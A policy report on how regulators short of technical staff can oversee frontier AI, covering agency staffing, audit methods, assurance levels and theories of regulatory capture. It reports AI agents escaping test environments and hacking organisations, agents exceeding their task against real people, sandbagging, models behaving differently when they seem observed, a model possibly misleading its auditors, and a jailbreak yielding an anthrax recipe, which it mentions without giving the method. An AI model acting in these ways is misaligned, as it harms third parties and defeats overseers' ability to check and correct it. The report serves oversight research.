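# How regulators without deep technical staff can credibly oversee frontier AI

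## Why regulators lack technical staff, and what credible oversight asks of them

Public authorities that oversee frontier AI check the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems that run on them. The handful of companies that train these models employ most of the people who understand them, pay those people far more than governments do, and hold nearly all the information about how the models behave before release. Authorities therefore usually start out short of engineers and data.

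Other regulators have also started without deep technical staff. When developing countries privatised telephone companies and opened their financial markets in the 1980s and 1990s, they set up agencies to supervise firms that knew far more than the agencies did. Those agencies borrowed staff, relied on private auditors, hired outside experts and joined networks of foreign regulators. Some gained expertise that way, while others ended up serving the firms or politicians.

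The AI version of the problem became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). The AI Act had put duties on the makers of such models since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The unit that would have to evaluate the models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

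In this report, a regulator is a public body that can legally force firms to follow rules, and a developer is a company that trains frontier AI models. In an audit, someone outside a firm, with access to non-public information, checks the firm's claims and practices against a standard. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and is one component of an audit. Secondment, which Indian officials call deputation, is a temporary loan of staff who keep a post or a career with the lender. A peer network is a standing arrangement through which regulators from different countries share information, methods or reviews of one another.

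Regulatory capture happens when regulated firms or politicians steer a regulator's decisions towards their own interests and away from the public's. *Regulating utilities* (2004), a policy brief by University of Manchester researchers for DFID, Britain's aid ministry, says that capture by politicians "may be an even greater danger" than capture by firms, because a government can bend regulation to help its own re-election.

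### Which part of the work needs engineers

Oversight consists of three jobs: setting a standard, checking whether firms meet it, and imposing consequences on those that don't. The US road-safety agency does the first two publicly. It runs cars with crash-test dummies into walls, analyses and publishes the results, and prescribes national standards, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

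Lawyers and generalists can do a fair amount of the standard-setting and most of the work of penalizing violations. A parliament can require developers to report serious incidents without help from machine-learning researchers, and an ordinary enforcement lawyer knows how to levy a fine. But good standards also require technical knowledge. In Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the Cambridge researcher Harry Law argued that setting a threshold for computing power, or specifying what must be auditable, takes people who know how developers train and deploy models.

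A lack of engineers makes it much harder for a regulator to find out whether an AI model's safeguards work. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes a session, watched by a reporter, in which four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused. The experts then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually got a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. An inspector with a checklist would have stopped at the refusal and recorded that the safeguard works, reaching the opposite finding about the same model only because the inspector lacked the experts' skill.

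A model can also fail a test because the question was flawed, and according to the think tank IFP, evaluators have to read through hundreds of pages of output to notice. Fines depend on this work too, because a developer will contest a large one, and a regulator that can't explain its evidence will probably lose.

### The regulators of the 1990s

Until the 1980s states usually owned and ran their telephone, power and water companies. Then Britain privatised its utilities, and developing countries followed in large numbers, with outside encouragement. Private owners of networks without competitors need regulation, and governments created about 200 regulatory bodies in some 130 countries within roughly a decade, according to *Outsourcing Regulation* (Tremolet, 2007). That count covers utilities such as telecoms, water and electricity, but not securities and banking supervisors.

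The new offices tended to be small and understaffed, and skilled people were scarce in the whole country, especially on public salaries. The incumbent, the established operator in the market, held the data, which put regulators at a disadvantage in setting prices. Under a price cap, the regulator lets prices rise each year by inflation minus the efficiency savings it expects from the firm. To estimate those savings, it has to forecast the firm's costs and revenues. Most of the figures come from the firm, which benefits from overstating its costs and understating its expected revenue. The main alternative, rate-of-return regulation, also depends on the firm's cost figures, because it allows the firm to recover its costs plus a satisfactory profit.

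The Manchester researchers sent questionnaires to 397 regulators in developing countries and got 60 replies, from 36 countries. The difficulty regulators reported most often was information asymmetry, meaning that the firm knows more than the regulator does. Of those who used price caps, 71% named it, as did 47% of those who used rate-of-return regulation. Regulators in 35 of the 36 countries said they had received training, yet 44% did not think they had a good understanding of regulatory methods. These numbers are rough because the response rate was 15%. If anything, they may understate regulators' difficulties, since the most overstretched offices presumably had the least time for questionnaires.

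Jaitly and Shah (2026), in *Regulation in India*, argue that the trouble with Indian regulators lies in the laws more than in a lack of knowledge. Officials often know their industry well, but the laws grant them sweeping powers with few checks, so they have little reason to analyse costs or justify their orders properly. India set up its securities regulator, SEBI, in 1988, at first without a statute, and gave it to a team from IDBI, a development bank, who knew far more about the subject than ordinary ministry officials. Jaitly and Shah treat this as a hopeful start to a project that mostly disappointed. They are also unimpressed with the results at the telecoms regulator, TRAI, which has about 300 employees for a single industry.

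Jaitly and Shah fairly warn against treating everything as a hiring problem. But SEBI and TRAI, India's securities and telecom regulators, have had decades to build up their knowledge, and a new authority for frontier AI has not. If Jaitly and Shah are right, such an authority needs good law in addition to engineers.

Telecoms, securities and banking regulation are the closest comparisons for AI oversight. In telecoms, one or two incumbents owned the network and all the data about it, much as a few developers hold the models. Securities regulators oversee fast-changing markets and rely on private accountants and brokers for much of the monitoring. Banks show their books to supervisors in confidence, operate across borders, and can cause harm far beyond their own customers. Water and power regulators also depend on companies for information, but the technology they oversee changes more slowly.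 These comparisons are weaker on measurement, because auditors can count a bank's money but there is no equally settled unit for how dangerous a model is.

### The AI authorities of late 2026

The EU AI Office has the strongest law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The two units that will enforce the law have 71 people in total, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that they needed at least 200.

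The European Commission is recruiting more staff for its AI Office, but slowly. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call with a September deadline, it estimated about 40 openings over 2027, on one-year contracts that it can extend to six years in total, budget permitting. To fill gaps in the meantime, it has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026).

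Britain's AI Security Institute has about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 job advert *Director AISI*. It attracts them partly by adding to civil-service pay. Base salaries for its researchers stop at £74,605, but a "technical allowance" adds another £70,395 at the top grade, according to the institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert. Even with the allowance, many of the staff have given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some of them call a "tour of duty", The New York Times reported. But the institute has no power to compel developers to do anything, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their top models.

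The American body was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a government loan lifts the 2026 total to about $15 million. IFP estimates that it would need $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, which would put the latter under 70 people. *Careers at CAISSI*, a page its parent agency NIST updated on 30 September, lists all six of the centre's teams as not hiring.

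| Authority | Staff | Pay for technical staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140, with 71 in the two enforcement units | About $55,000–120,000 in 2025, lightly taxed (Transformer) | Demand information and model access, order corrections, restrict a model, fine |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 200, over 100 of them technical | £65,000–145,000 (AI Security Institute) | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
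| US CAISSI | Probably under 70 | Standard federal scale stops near $195,000 (IFP) | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |

Money is only part of the reason. The EU and the US will hire only their own citizens for these posts, while the British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is "very small" in any case. In 2025 at least two people left the AI Office, which has legal powers, for the British institute, which does not.

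Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes similar to Britain's. Governments with less money have to recruit from the same few people. Gao reported that even in the EU, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, which national office would be its contact point for market surveillance under the AI Act.

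The European powers in the table are law. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts from the Scientific Panel to do so, with access that can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

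As of July, the corresponding powers in the United States existed only in proposed legislation. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee had taken up in June, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The Great American AI Act, then an unintroduced draft, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would audit developers. Developers would have to have a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

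### What would count as success

Credible oversight means that outsiders have reason to believe the findings and that firms expect to be sanctioned if they break the rules. Hiring good people doesn't guarantee either. CAISSI is a useful case because it is tiny but, according to Transformer, has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

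Its findings no longer reach the public. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed the centre to stop publishing its evaluations, and in November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that it had stopped. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff were now informally reporting to a White House office. The administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The move may bring the centre more money and prominence, as some people think, but an outsider who hears that a model passed its tests now has no report to read and has a reason to wonder who approved the result.

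In April, Britain's AI Security Institute got access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had held back because of its hacking abilities. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. But it keeps a lot of its other research private, so outsiders can check only part of its work.

Expected sanctions are harder to observe, since the ones that work best are rarely used. A reasonable sign of them would be developers changing their behaviour before a regulator acts, because they assume it will find the problem and act on it. It also matters that the sanction follows from the finding. In 2026 the US government took the drastic step of putting export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but according to Transformer the tests had little influence, and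 the decision came out of a contest among people the president listens to. A developer watching that would have good reason to put its effort into lobbying and little reason to worry about the tests.

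## What an audit of a frontier AI model involves

Outsiders will believe a finding about a model only if they trust whoever produced it and know how much access that person had to the company. AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). But in September, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit entails.

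*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal so far. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate models and would presumably do some of the auditing, but they write frankly about what auditors would miss.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer says that its new chatbot will not help an amateur make a biological weapon. To make this claim testable, the auditor first has to specify which version of the model it covers, which safeguards are running, and what counts as help, given that textbooks already offer some. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose the measures themselves and write down the criteria for success before seeing any results, as scientists do when they pre-register a trial. For now, evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts that they negotiate with each developer.

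The auditor next needs access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send questions and read the answers, much as a customer would. One usable recipe would disprove the claim, but testing this way can't prove it, because even after a thousand refusals the next phrasing might work. It helps a lot if the company also supplies a version with the safeguards switched off. If that version can produce a recipe, the claim depends entirely on the safeguards, and if it can't, they matter less.

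Model internals are the weights, the numbers the company sets by training, and the activations, the numbers the model computes while answering. An auditor who has them can retrain the model slightly to see whether its refusals disappear, or look for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Training records cover the data and computing power used to train a model, and an auditor could use them to discover a second model that the company had not disclosed. An auditor who has the company's internal test results can rerun a sample of the tests and check whether the company selected only favorable results.

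Auditors learn whether staff follow the written procedures by interviewing them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks interviews matter most. He told Krywko that an auditor who is given a million documents can't get anything done, just like one who is given none.

Few evaluators get most of this. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most could only query the models. In May 2026 about 40 experts, some from AI companies, met at RUSI, a defence think tank. According to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, they had no shared definition of access and thought that queries alone were becoming inadequate. They also worried that deeper access would expose trade secrets and give hackers another way in. Auditors who see a model's internals would therefore probably work on the company's premises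 or on laptops it has locked down. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor count the refusal against it, as financial auditors normally do.

The auditor would then begin the evaluations, testing the weapons claim with a private set of questions about dangerous biology and having specialists attack the safeguards. The questions have to stay private because a company could ruin the test by training its next model on them. Auditors can plant marked items among the questions to find out later whether this happened. They also have to confirm that the system they tested is the one customers use. A company can relax a filter or connect a new tool without changing the model, and the system may then behave quite differently.

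Judging a model's safeguards requires measuring how hard they are to bypass, not only whether they can be bypassed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) times how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

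So the auditor in the example will probably find a way in, and then has to decide whether needing several hours of expert work would stop an amateur. It might, depending on whether the company would notice the attempts and close the account, and whether an expert is likely to post the method online for amateurs to copy. No measurement settles this, and two competent auditors could disagree.

The audit report sets out the scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and how much assurance the audit provides. The company can correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor records the company's objections. Outsiders would usually get a redacted version, while the company's board, and in some cases the regulator, would get the full report.

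Such a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give it a time limit and tie it to conditions such as the model version and safety settings. If the company changed one of these conditions, the certificate would drop to a lower grade until the auditor reviewed it again. They suggest reviewing slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, adding a review after each major release or serious incident, and using software to monitor day-to-day behaviour. There is no agreement yet on how big a change must be to count.

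### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits that reach the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how far the auditor relies on the company's word. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the dates in the last column are forecasts they made in January 2026.

| Level | Length | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | When feasible |
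|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says about itself, including how it trained the model | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | That the parts examined are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
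| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 is the best current practice. In the weapons example, an AAL-1 auditor could write that three weeks of testing turned up no reliable way for an amateur to get a recipe. The auditor could conclude very little from this about the developer's other models or about versions that only the developer's staff use. Brundage and colleagues count a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks by METR, a non-profit evaluator, among the first audits at this level. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI.

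At AAL-2 the auditor gets partial access to the internals, reads unredacted safety documents, interviews staff from several departments and reruns some of the company's tests. This should catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but a company that set out to hide something could probably still do it. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.

The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed. A METR inquiry in the summer had some features of an AAL-2 audit. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, three researchers visited OpenAI's offices, interviewed nine staff in some depth and read the agents' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But they had six days, where an AAL-2 audit takes months, and they studied one incident rather than a company's safety practices.

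The top two levels aren't feasible yet because the auditor would need tools that don't exist in usable form. At AAL-3 an auditor must be able to confirm that the company has no large undisclosed training runs. This means accounting for the use of all its chips, with cryptographic evidence that the logs are genuine. Researchers haven't worked out how to do this reliably at scale. An AAL-3 audit would also need teams that stay for years, funding from outside the company, and an oversight body to inspect the audit itself, and these arrangements aren't in place either.

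At AAL-4 the auditor assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced visits and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control, and think that an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need it. Some of the necessary tools are at an early stage. OpenMined has tried out a system that lets an auditor test a model without seeing the model or showing the company the test. It ran the trial with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems outside normal use.

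### What makes the work hard

The computing for an audit can be expensive. METR estimates that in six days its three researchers used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for an entire AAL-1 audit, and 4% of what Congress gives the American testing centre each year.

The money went on reading about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Three people can't read that much in a week, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on an OpenAI model. The agents made mistakes that the researchers took a while to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the researchers. AI tools may make audits cheaper, but Brundage and colleagues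 expect that auditors may have to spend the savings on more thorough checks as the stakes rise.

The researchers couldn't see everything. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down, and they had to request data instead of looking in OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed scope didn't cover whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. After a first visit of two days, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, and the extra data led them to revise the report substantially. METR was understandably grateful, but the quality of the findings depended on how helpful OpenAI chose to be.

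Finding the right people is also hard. Krywko reports Chiodo's view that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because people can't audit work they don't know how to do. A team without a specialist in training data, for example, would have to rely on the company's account of that data. A lead auditor can hire subcontractors to fill the gaps. But many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies, and excluding them all might leave too few candidates. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding equity in the company they audit but let other team members hold it if they disclose it.

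Models also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues for the non-profit AI lab Transluce, gave Anthropic's Claude identical tasks under 280 user identities, split equally among well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities, and ordinary Americans. With the well-known people in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and it graded answers slightly more harshly.

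The effect was bigger for some individuals. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious when it seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence when the user seemed to be Askell rather than an ordinary user. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, so an auditor reading it wouldn't notice the change.

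Zhong and colleagues found that identity had small average effects on Claude's behaviour, and nothing obviously harmful. But eight of the ten identities that shifted its behaviour most were those of AI safety researchers, the sort of people who do audits. This is a problem for auditors, and using invented names doesn't solve it, because a model may do something with a real, important person that it never does with a fictional one.

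Chiodo thinks auditors should sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Real conversations can show auditors how a model behaves now, but they need tests to find out what it would do in situations that haven't come up yet. Steinhardt said, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

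*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. The trend matters for more than audits before release, because AISI also counts monitoring models in use and investigating incidents as oversight (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*).

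### How it compares with older kinds of inspection

Inspectors have long checked banks, phone companies and factories. Auditing an AI model is harder, and five factors explain much of the difference: whether a settled standard exists, whether a second person could repeat the measurement, how fast the audited system changes, how many people are qualified to check it, and where the firm is based.

| Property | Bank's loan book | Telecoms tariff | Factory's emissions | Frontier AI model |
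|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled standard | Yes, with judgement about future losses | Yes, the approved price list | Yes, a legal limit | No |
| Repeatable measurement | Mostly | Yes | Mostly, if the plant runs as usual | Partly |
| Pace of change | Months to years | Months to years | Years | Days to weeks |
| Qualified people | Many | Many for checking prices, fewer for costs | Many | Very few |
| Where the firm is based | Usually has a local licence | In the country, with its network | In the country | Usually abroad |

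The tariff is the easiest to check, because an official with the approved price list can make a few calls and look at the bill. Working out whether the price is fair given the firm's costs takes far more skill, and this is the part regulators in the Manchester survey struggled with.

To audit a loan book, an auditor reads the files for a sample of loans and checks whether the borrowers are paying and what the collateral would sell for. A second auditor could repeat those checks with the same files. Estimating how much money the bank will lose is harder, and banks have collapsed soon after clean audits, but auditors at least agree on what counts as a loss.

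Emissions inspections are the closest match to AI audits in one respect, because a factory, like a model, may perform better when it is being tested. A manager who knows an inspector is coming to check the chimney's emissions against the limit can turn on the filters that morning. The inspector can avoid this by arriving unannounced. An AI auditor would have to conceal the test from the model itself, and nobody is sure how to do that.

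AI audits do badly on all five properties. AISI says that the practices it hopes to develop with companies "could later inform formal technical standards", so a settled standard is still some way off. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) says that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk. Measurements depend on the tester's skill, as the anthrax session at the institute showed, and on the system's exact settings at the time of the test.

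Most countries have no frontier developer of their own, so their regulators are host regulators, supervising firms based abroad. Only the home regulator, in the country where the firm is based, has easy access to its staff and training logs. A foreign bank or phone company normally needs a local licence, which the host can threaten to revoke, but an AI company can sell its chatbot over the internet without opening an office. Models with freely downloadable weights are a partial exception, since any regulator can run them on its own machines, though the company's training records and staff remain out of reach.

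### What a ten-person regulator could check

Ten generalists could do useful work. If the law requires developers to publish a safety framework, as California's SB 53 does for the largest ones, they can check that the document exists, was published on time and covers every topic the law lists. They can read an audit report for its scope and exclusions, check whether the auditor has disclosed any ties to the company, and compare the model version in the report with the one on sale, asking the company what changed if they differ. They can also check whether they hear about incidents before newspapers report them, which regulators in Europe did not in July.

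They can type forbidden requests into the public product too, though only a dangerous answer would tell them much.

Regulators without deep technical staff could not tell whether a company's safety framework is any good. They also could not rerun the company's evaluations, notice that a model was sandbagging, find a hidden training run, or decide whether a safeguard that takes experts several hours to break is strong enough. A single inquiry of METR's size might use up a large part of their annual budget, and they would have trouble finding three people able to carry it out.

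Some of the tests are also dangerous to run. In August AISI reported that AI agents it had given internet access for a hacking test had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Several of its teams then worked with NCSC, the national cyber security agency, to tighten the agents' internet access and monitor tests as they ran. AISI could not resume most of its evaluations until the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An office of ten shouldn't attempt tests like these and would have to get the results from someone else.

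## How dependence on industry knowledge turns into capture

A small office that can't test a model itself will get most of its information from the developer, or from people who work closely with it. That dependence turns into capture when both sides gain from distorting the information, or when neither notices the distortion. Economists and lawyers have described several ways this happens, mostly by studying utilities in poor countries and agencies in the United States, and they disagree on whether anyone has to be dishonest.

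### Industries that buy their own rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it mainly benefits them. In his account, an industry gives a political party votes and resources, such as campaign money and jobs for party workers. In return, it can ask for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products, or officially fixed prices.

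Barriers to competition are often worth more to an industry than cash. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and Stigler estimated that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. But refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. Voters tolerate such schemes because each of them loses too little to justify the effort of finding out about the loss, while the industry stands to lose a lot and so follows the issue closely.

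Stigler's best example is trucking. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, weight limits were tighter in states with short railway journeys, where trucks were a bigger threat to the railways. His other test, on which occupations got licensing laws and when, had weaker results, and more than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant. He overclaimed, according to a largely admiring reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later.

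Expertise hardly matters in this account. A commission could understand trucking perfectly and still set the limits the railways wanted, because the politicians behind it wanted them too. Stigler thought it pointless to preach to commissioners. Reformers would have to change the commission's political support and reward its members for something other than their services to the firms. On his view, it also matters which developers welcome a new AI rule. Even the cheapest compulsory audit would be a real obstacle for a small developer, unless the law exempted small firms, but a trivial cost for the largest.

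### The price of an honest report

In a model by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, capture happens because a supervisor knows something that the government doesn't. *Regulation of Utilities in Developing Countries* (Wren-Lewis, 2010) sets out a version of this model for a monopoly such as an electricity company.

The company's costs are either low or high, and the government doesn't know which. It pays a supervisor to find out, and she sometimes succeeds. She can't invent a finding, because she would need evidence for it, but she can hide one and report that she couldn't tell. The government then has to leave a low-cost company some extra profit, D, because the company could otherwise pretend its costs were high.

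The company would pay up to D to keep her quiet. But a bribe is worth less to her than it costs the company, because they have to disguise it, perhaps as a contract for a cousin's firm, and someone may catch them. If a payment of 1 is worth only k to her, where k is between 0 and 1, the company's best offer is worth kD. The government can match it by paying her kD whenever she reports that costs are low.

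Suppose the public would hand the company D = 100 if the supervisor hid what she knew, and that a fraction k of a bribe's value reaches her. If k is 0.3, an honest report has to earn her at least 30. If k is 0.8, because bribes are easy to hide, it has to earn her at least 80. When every supervisor is corruptible, paying for honest reports is always worthwhile, because kD is less than the D that the public would otherwise hand to the company.

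This predicts that supervisors in the most corrupt countries should get the largest rewards. Wren-Lewis points out that they instead seem to have weaker financial incentives than supervisors in rich countries, and to collude more often. One explanation is that some supervisors are honest and the government can't tell which, so part of the reward goes to people who would have reported anyway. Suppose half of supervisors would take a bribe. If the government pays no reward, it loses 100 half the time, or 50 on average. Paying 30 for each report is cheaper than that, but paying 80 isn't. So even a well-meaning government may do best to tolerate some corruption when k is high.

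Laffont, in *Regulation and Development* (2005), expected k to be high in developing countries because side payments are harder to trace there and people may approve of some of them, such as those within a family or village. Governments there also find it hard to reward auditors for good work or impose heavy penalties. Taxes are more wasteful too, which makes any reward more expensive. Raising 1 unit of revenue costs citizens about 1.3 units in rich countries and an estimated 2.2 to 3.5 in Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines.

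Laffont's work suggests that one way to save money on rewards is to let the company keep less of what it saves by cutting costs. The company then has less profit to protect, but also less reason to cut costs.

The other option is to have two supervisors collect similar information. If both find the truth, each expects the other to report it, so hiding it is useless and neither needs a reward. Suppose each has an independent 50% chance of finding out, and k is 0.8. One office using both methods would learn the truth 75% of the time and earn 80 each time, or 60 on average. With two separate offices, the government pays only when exactly one succeeds, which happens 50% of the time, so it pays 40 on average. This fails if the two supervisors make a deal with each other, which is easier in countries where bribery is also easier.

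With frontier AI, a developer could gain an enormous amount by hiding a bad test result. If hiding one to avoid a delayed launch were worth $1 billion, and bribery were so risky that only one cent of every dollar spent on it reached the tester, the government would still have to pay the tester $10 million for an honest report. That is as much as Congress gives the American testing centre in a year. No government will pay that, so it would have to make bribes even harder to hide or have someone else repeat the test.

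*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that a firm may prefer to reward a lenient regulator with a later job rather than a bribe, because the hiring is public and regulators still in office learn that the firm keeps its promises. The paper finds that a blanket ban on such jobs is usually less efficient than deciding whether a regulator may take one based on what they reported.

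### Weak institutions and captured governments

Wren-Lewis and Antonio Estache, his co-author on the original survey, sort the problems of regulation in developing countries into four weaknesses. Limited capacity is a shortage of money and skilled staff. Limited accountability means that nobody can effectively hold the regulator or the government to account, which makes collusion easier. Limited commitment means that the government can't bind itself to a contract. In Latin America, more than 40% of non-telecoms concessions granted between 1985 and 2000 were renegotiated, mostly at the government's request. Limited fiscal efficiency means that the state can't raise enough tax to subsidise services for people who can't pay.

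Mali ran into several of these problems at once. In 2000 it privatised its water and electricity company on foreign advice, with prices that were supposed to cover costs and an independent regulator to keep politicians out. People couldn't afford the prices, so the government had to subsidise them, which brought politicians back into constant negotiations with the company. In practice, the regulator lost its independence. An attempt to renegotiate the whole contract in 2005 failed, and the foreign operator left soon afterwards.

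Addressing one weakness in a regulator can make another worse. A regulator with little capacity does better with a price cap because enforcing it requires less precise knowledge of the firm's costs. But a cap also leaves an efficient firm with more profit to hide, which is dangerous where accountability is weak. Wren-Lewis therefore rejects a single best practice for all developing countries.

The supervisor model assumes that the government wants to hear the truth. But a government that favours the firm may prefer to let it keep its extra profit and save the cost of rewarding honest supervisors. *What Anti-Corruption Policy Can Learn from Theories of Sector Regulation* (Estache and Wren-Lewis, 2010) therefore separates the capture of information, where a firm pays an auditor to hide something, from the capture of decisions, where it influences whoever sets the policy. A firm can also bypass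 the regulator and influence the politicians who control the agency.

Politicians may also want the money for themselves. In the late 1970s Liberia earned over $24 million a year, about a tenth of public revenue, by letting foreign ships sail under its flag. Within two years of Samuel Doe's coup in 1980, that income had fallen to a third of its earlier level. US investigators suggested that shippers had to pay in cash, which the finance minister collected in person at the harbour.

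Governments can do this more quietly by underfunding the agency. Wren-Lewis reports that they sometimes withhold funds deliberately to undermine a regulator. An AI institute that relies on one minister for its budget or for permission to publish is exposed to the same pressure, however good its staff are.

### Capture without a bribe

Most agencies in rich countries employ career civil servants who don't take bribes, yet many rulings favour the firms. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, explain this solely by the regulator's wish to save effort. The government pays the regulator to study the firm's costs but can't judge how good the study is. The firm offers the regulator a free but less accurate study of its own. The regulator can pass that one on without any agreement with the firm. Doing so saves the regulator work and lets the firm keep more profit, because the government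 knows less about the firm's costs.

In an example with invented numbers, the regulator's own study would cost it 10 and be right 90% of the time, while the firm's is free and right 70% of the time. If the government pays 10 for any study, a regulator that does its own work breaks even and one that forwards the firm's study keeps 10. To get the regulator to do its own study, the government would have to pay only when events prove the study right, and pay at least 50, because a 20-point gain in accuracy has to cover a cost of 10. If the firm's study were right 85% of the time, the government would have to pay at least 200. Agrell and Gautier conclude that a sensible government will sometimes tolerate soft capture, when the firm's information is nearly as good as the regulator's.

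Paying regulators by results would be especially hard in AI safety, because a regulator that approves a dangerous model may never see an accident that reveals the mistake. A monopoly's true costs, by contrast, tend to become known.

In the model, the firm sends a decent study only because the regulator could otherwise produce a better one. A regulator with little skill gets very noisy information from the firm, or none. So it is worth keeping experts on staff even if they rarely do the analysis themselves, because the firm's submissions get better when someone could check them.

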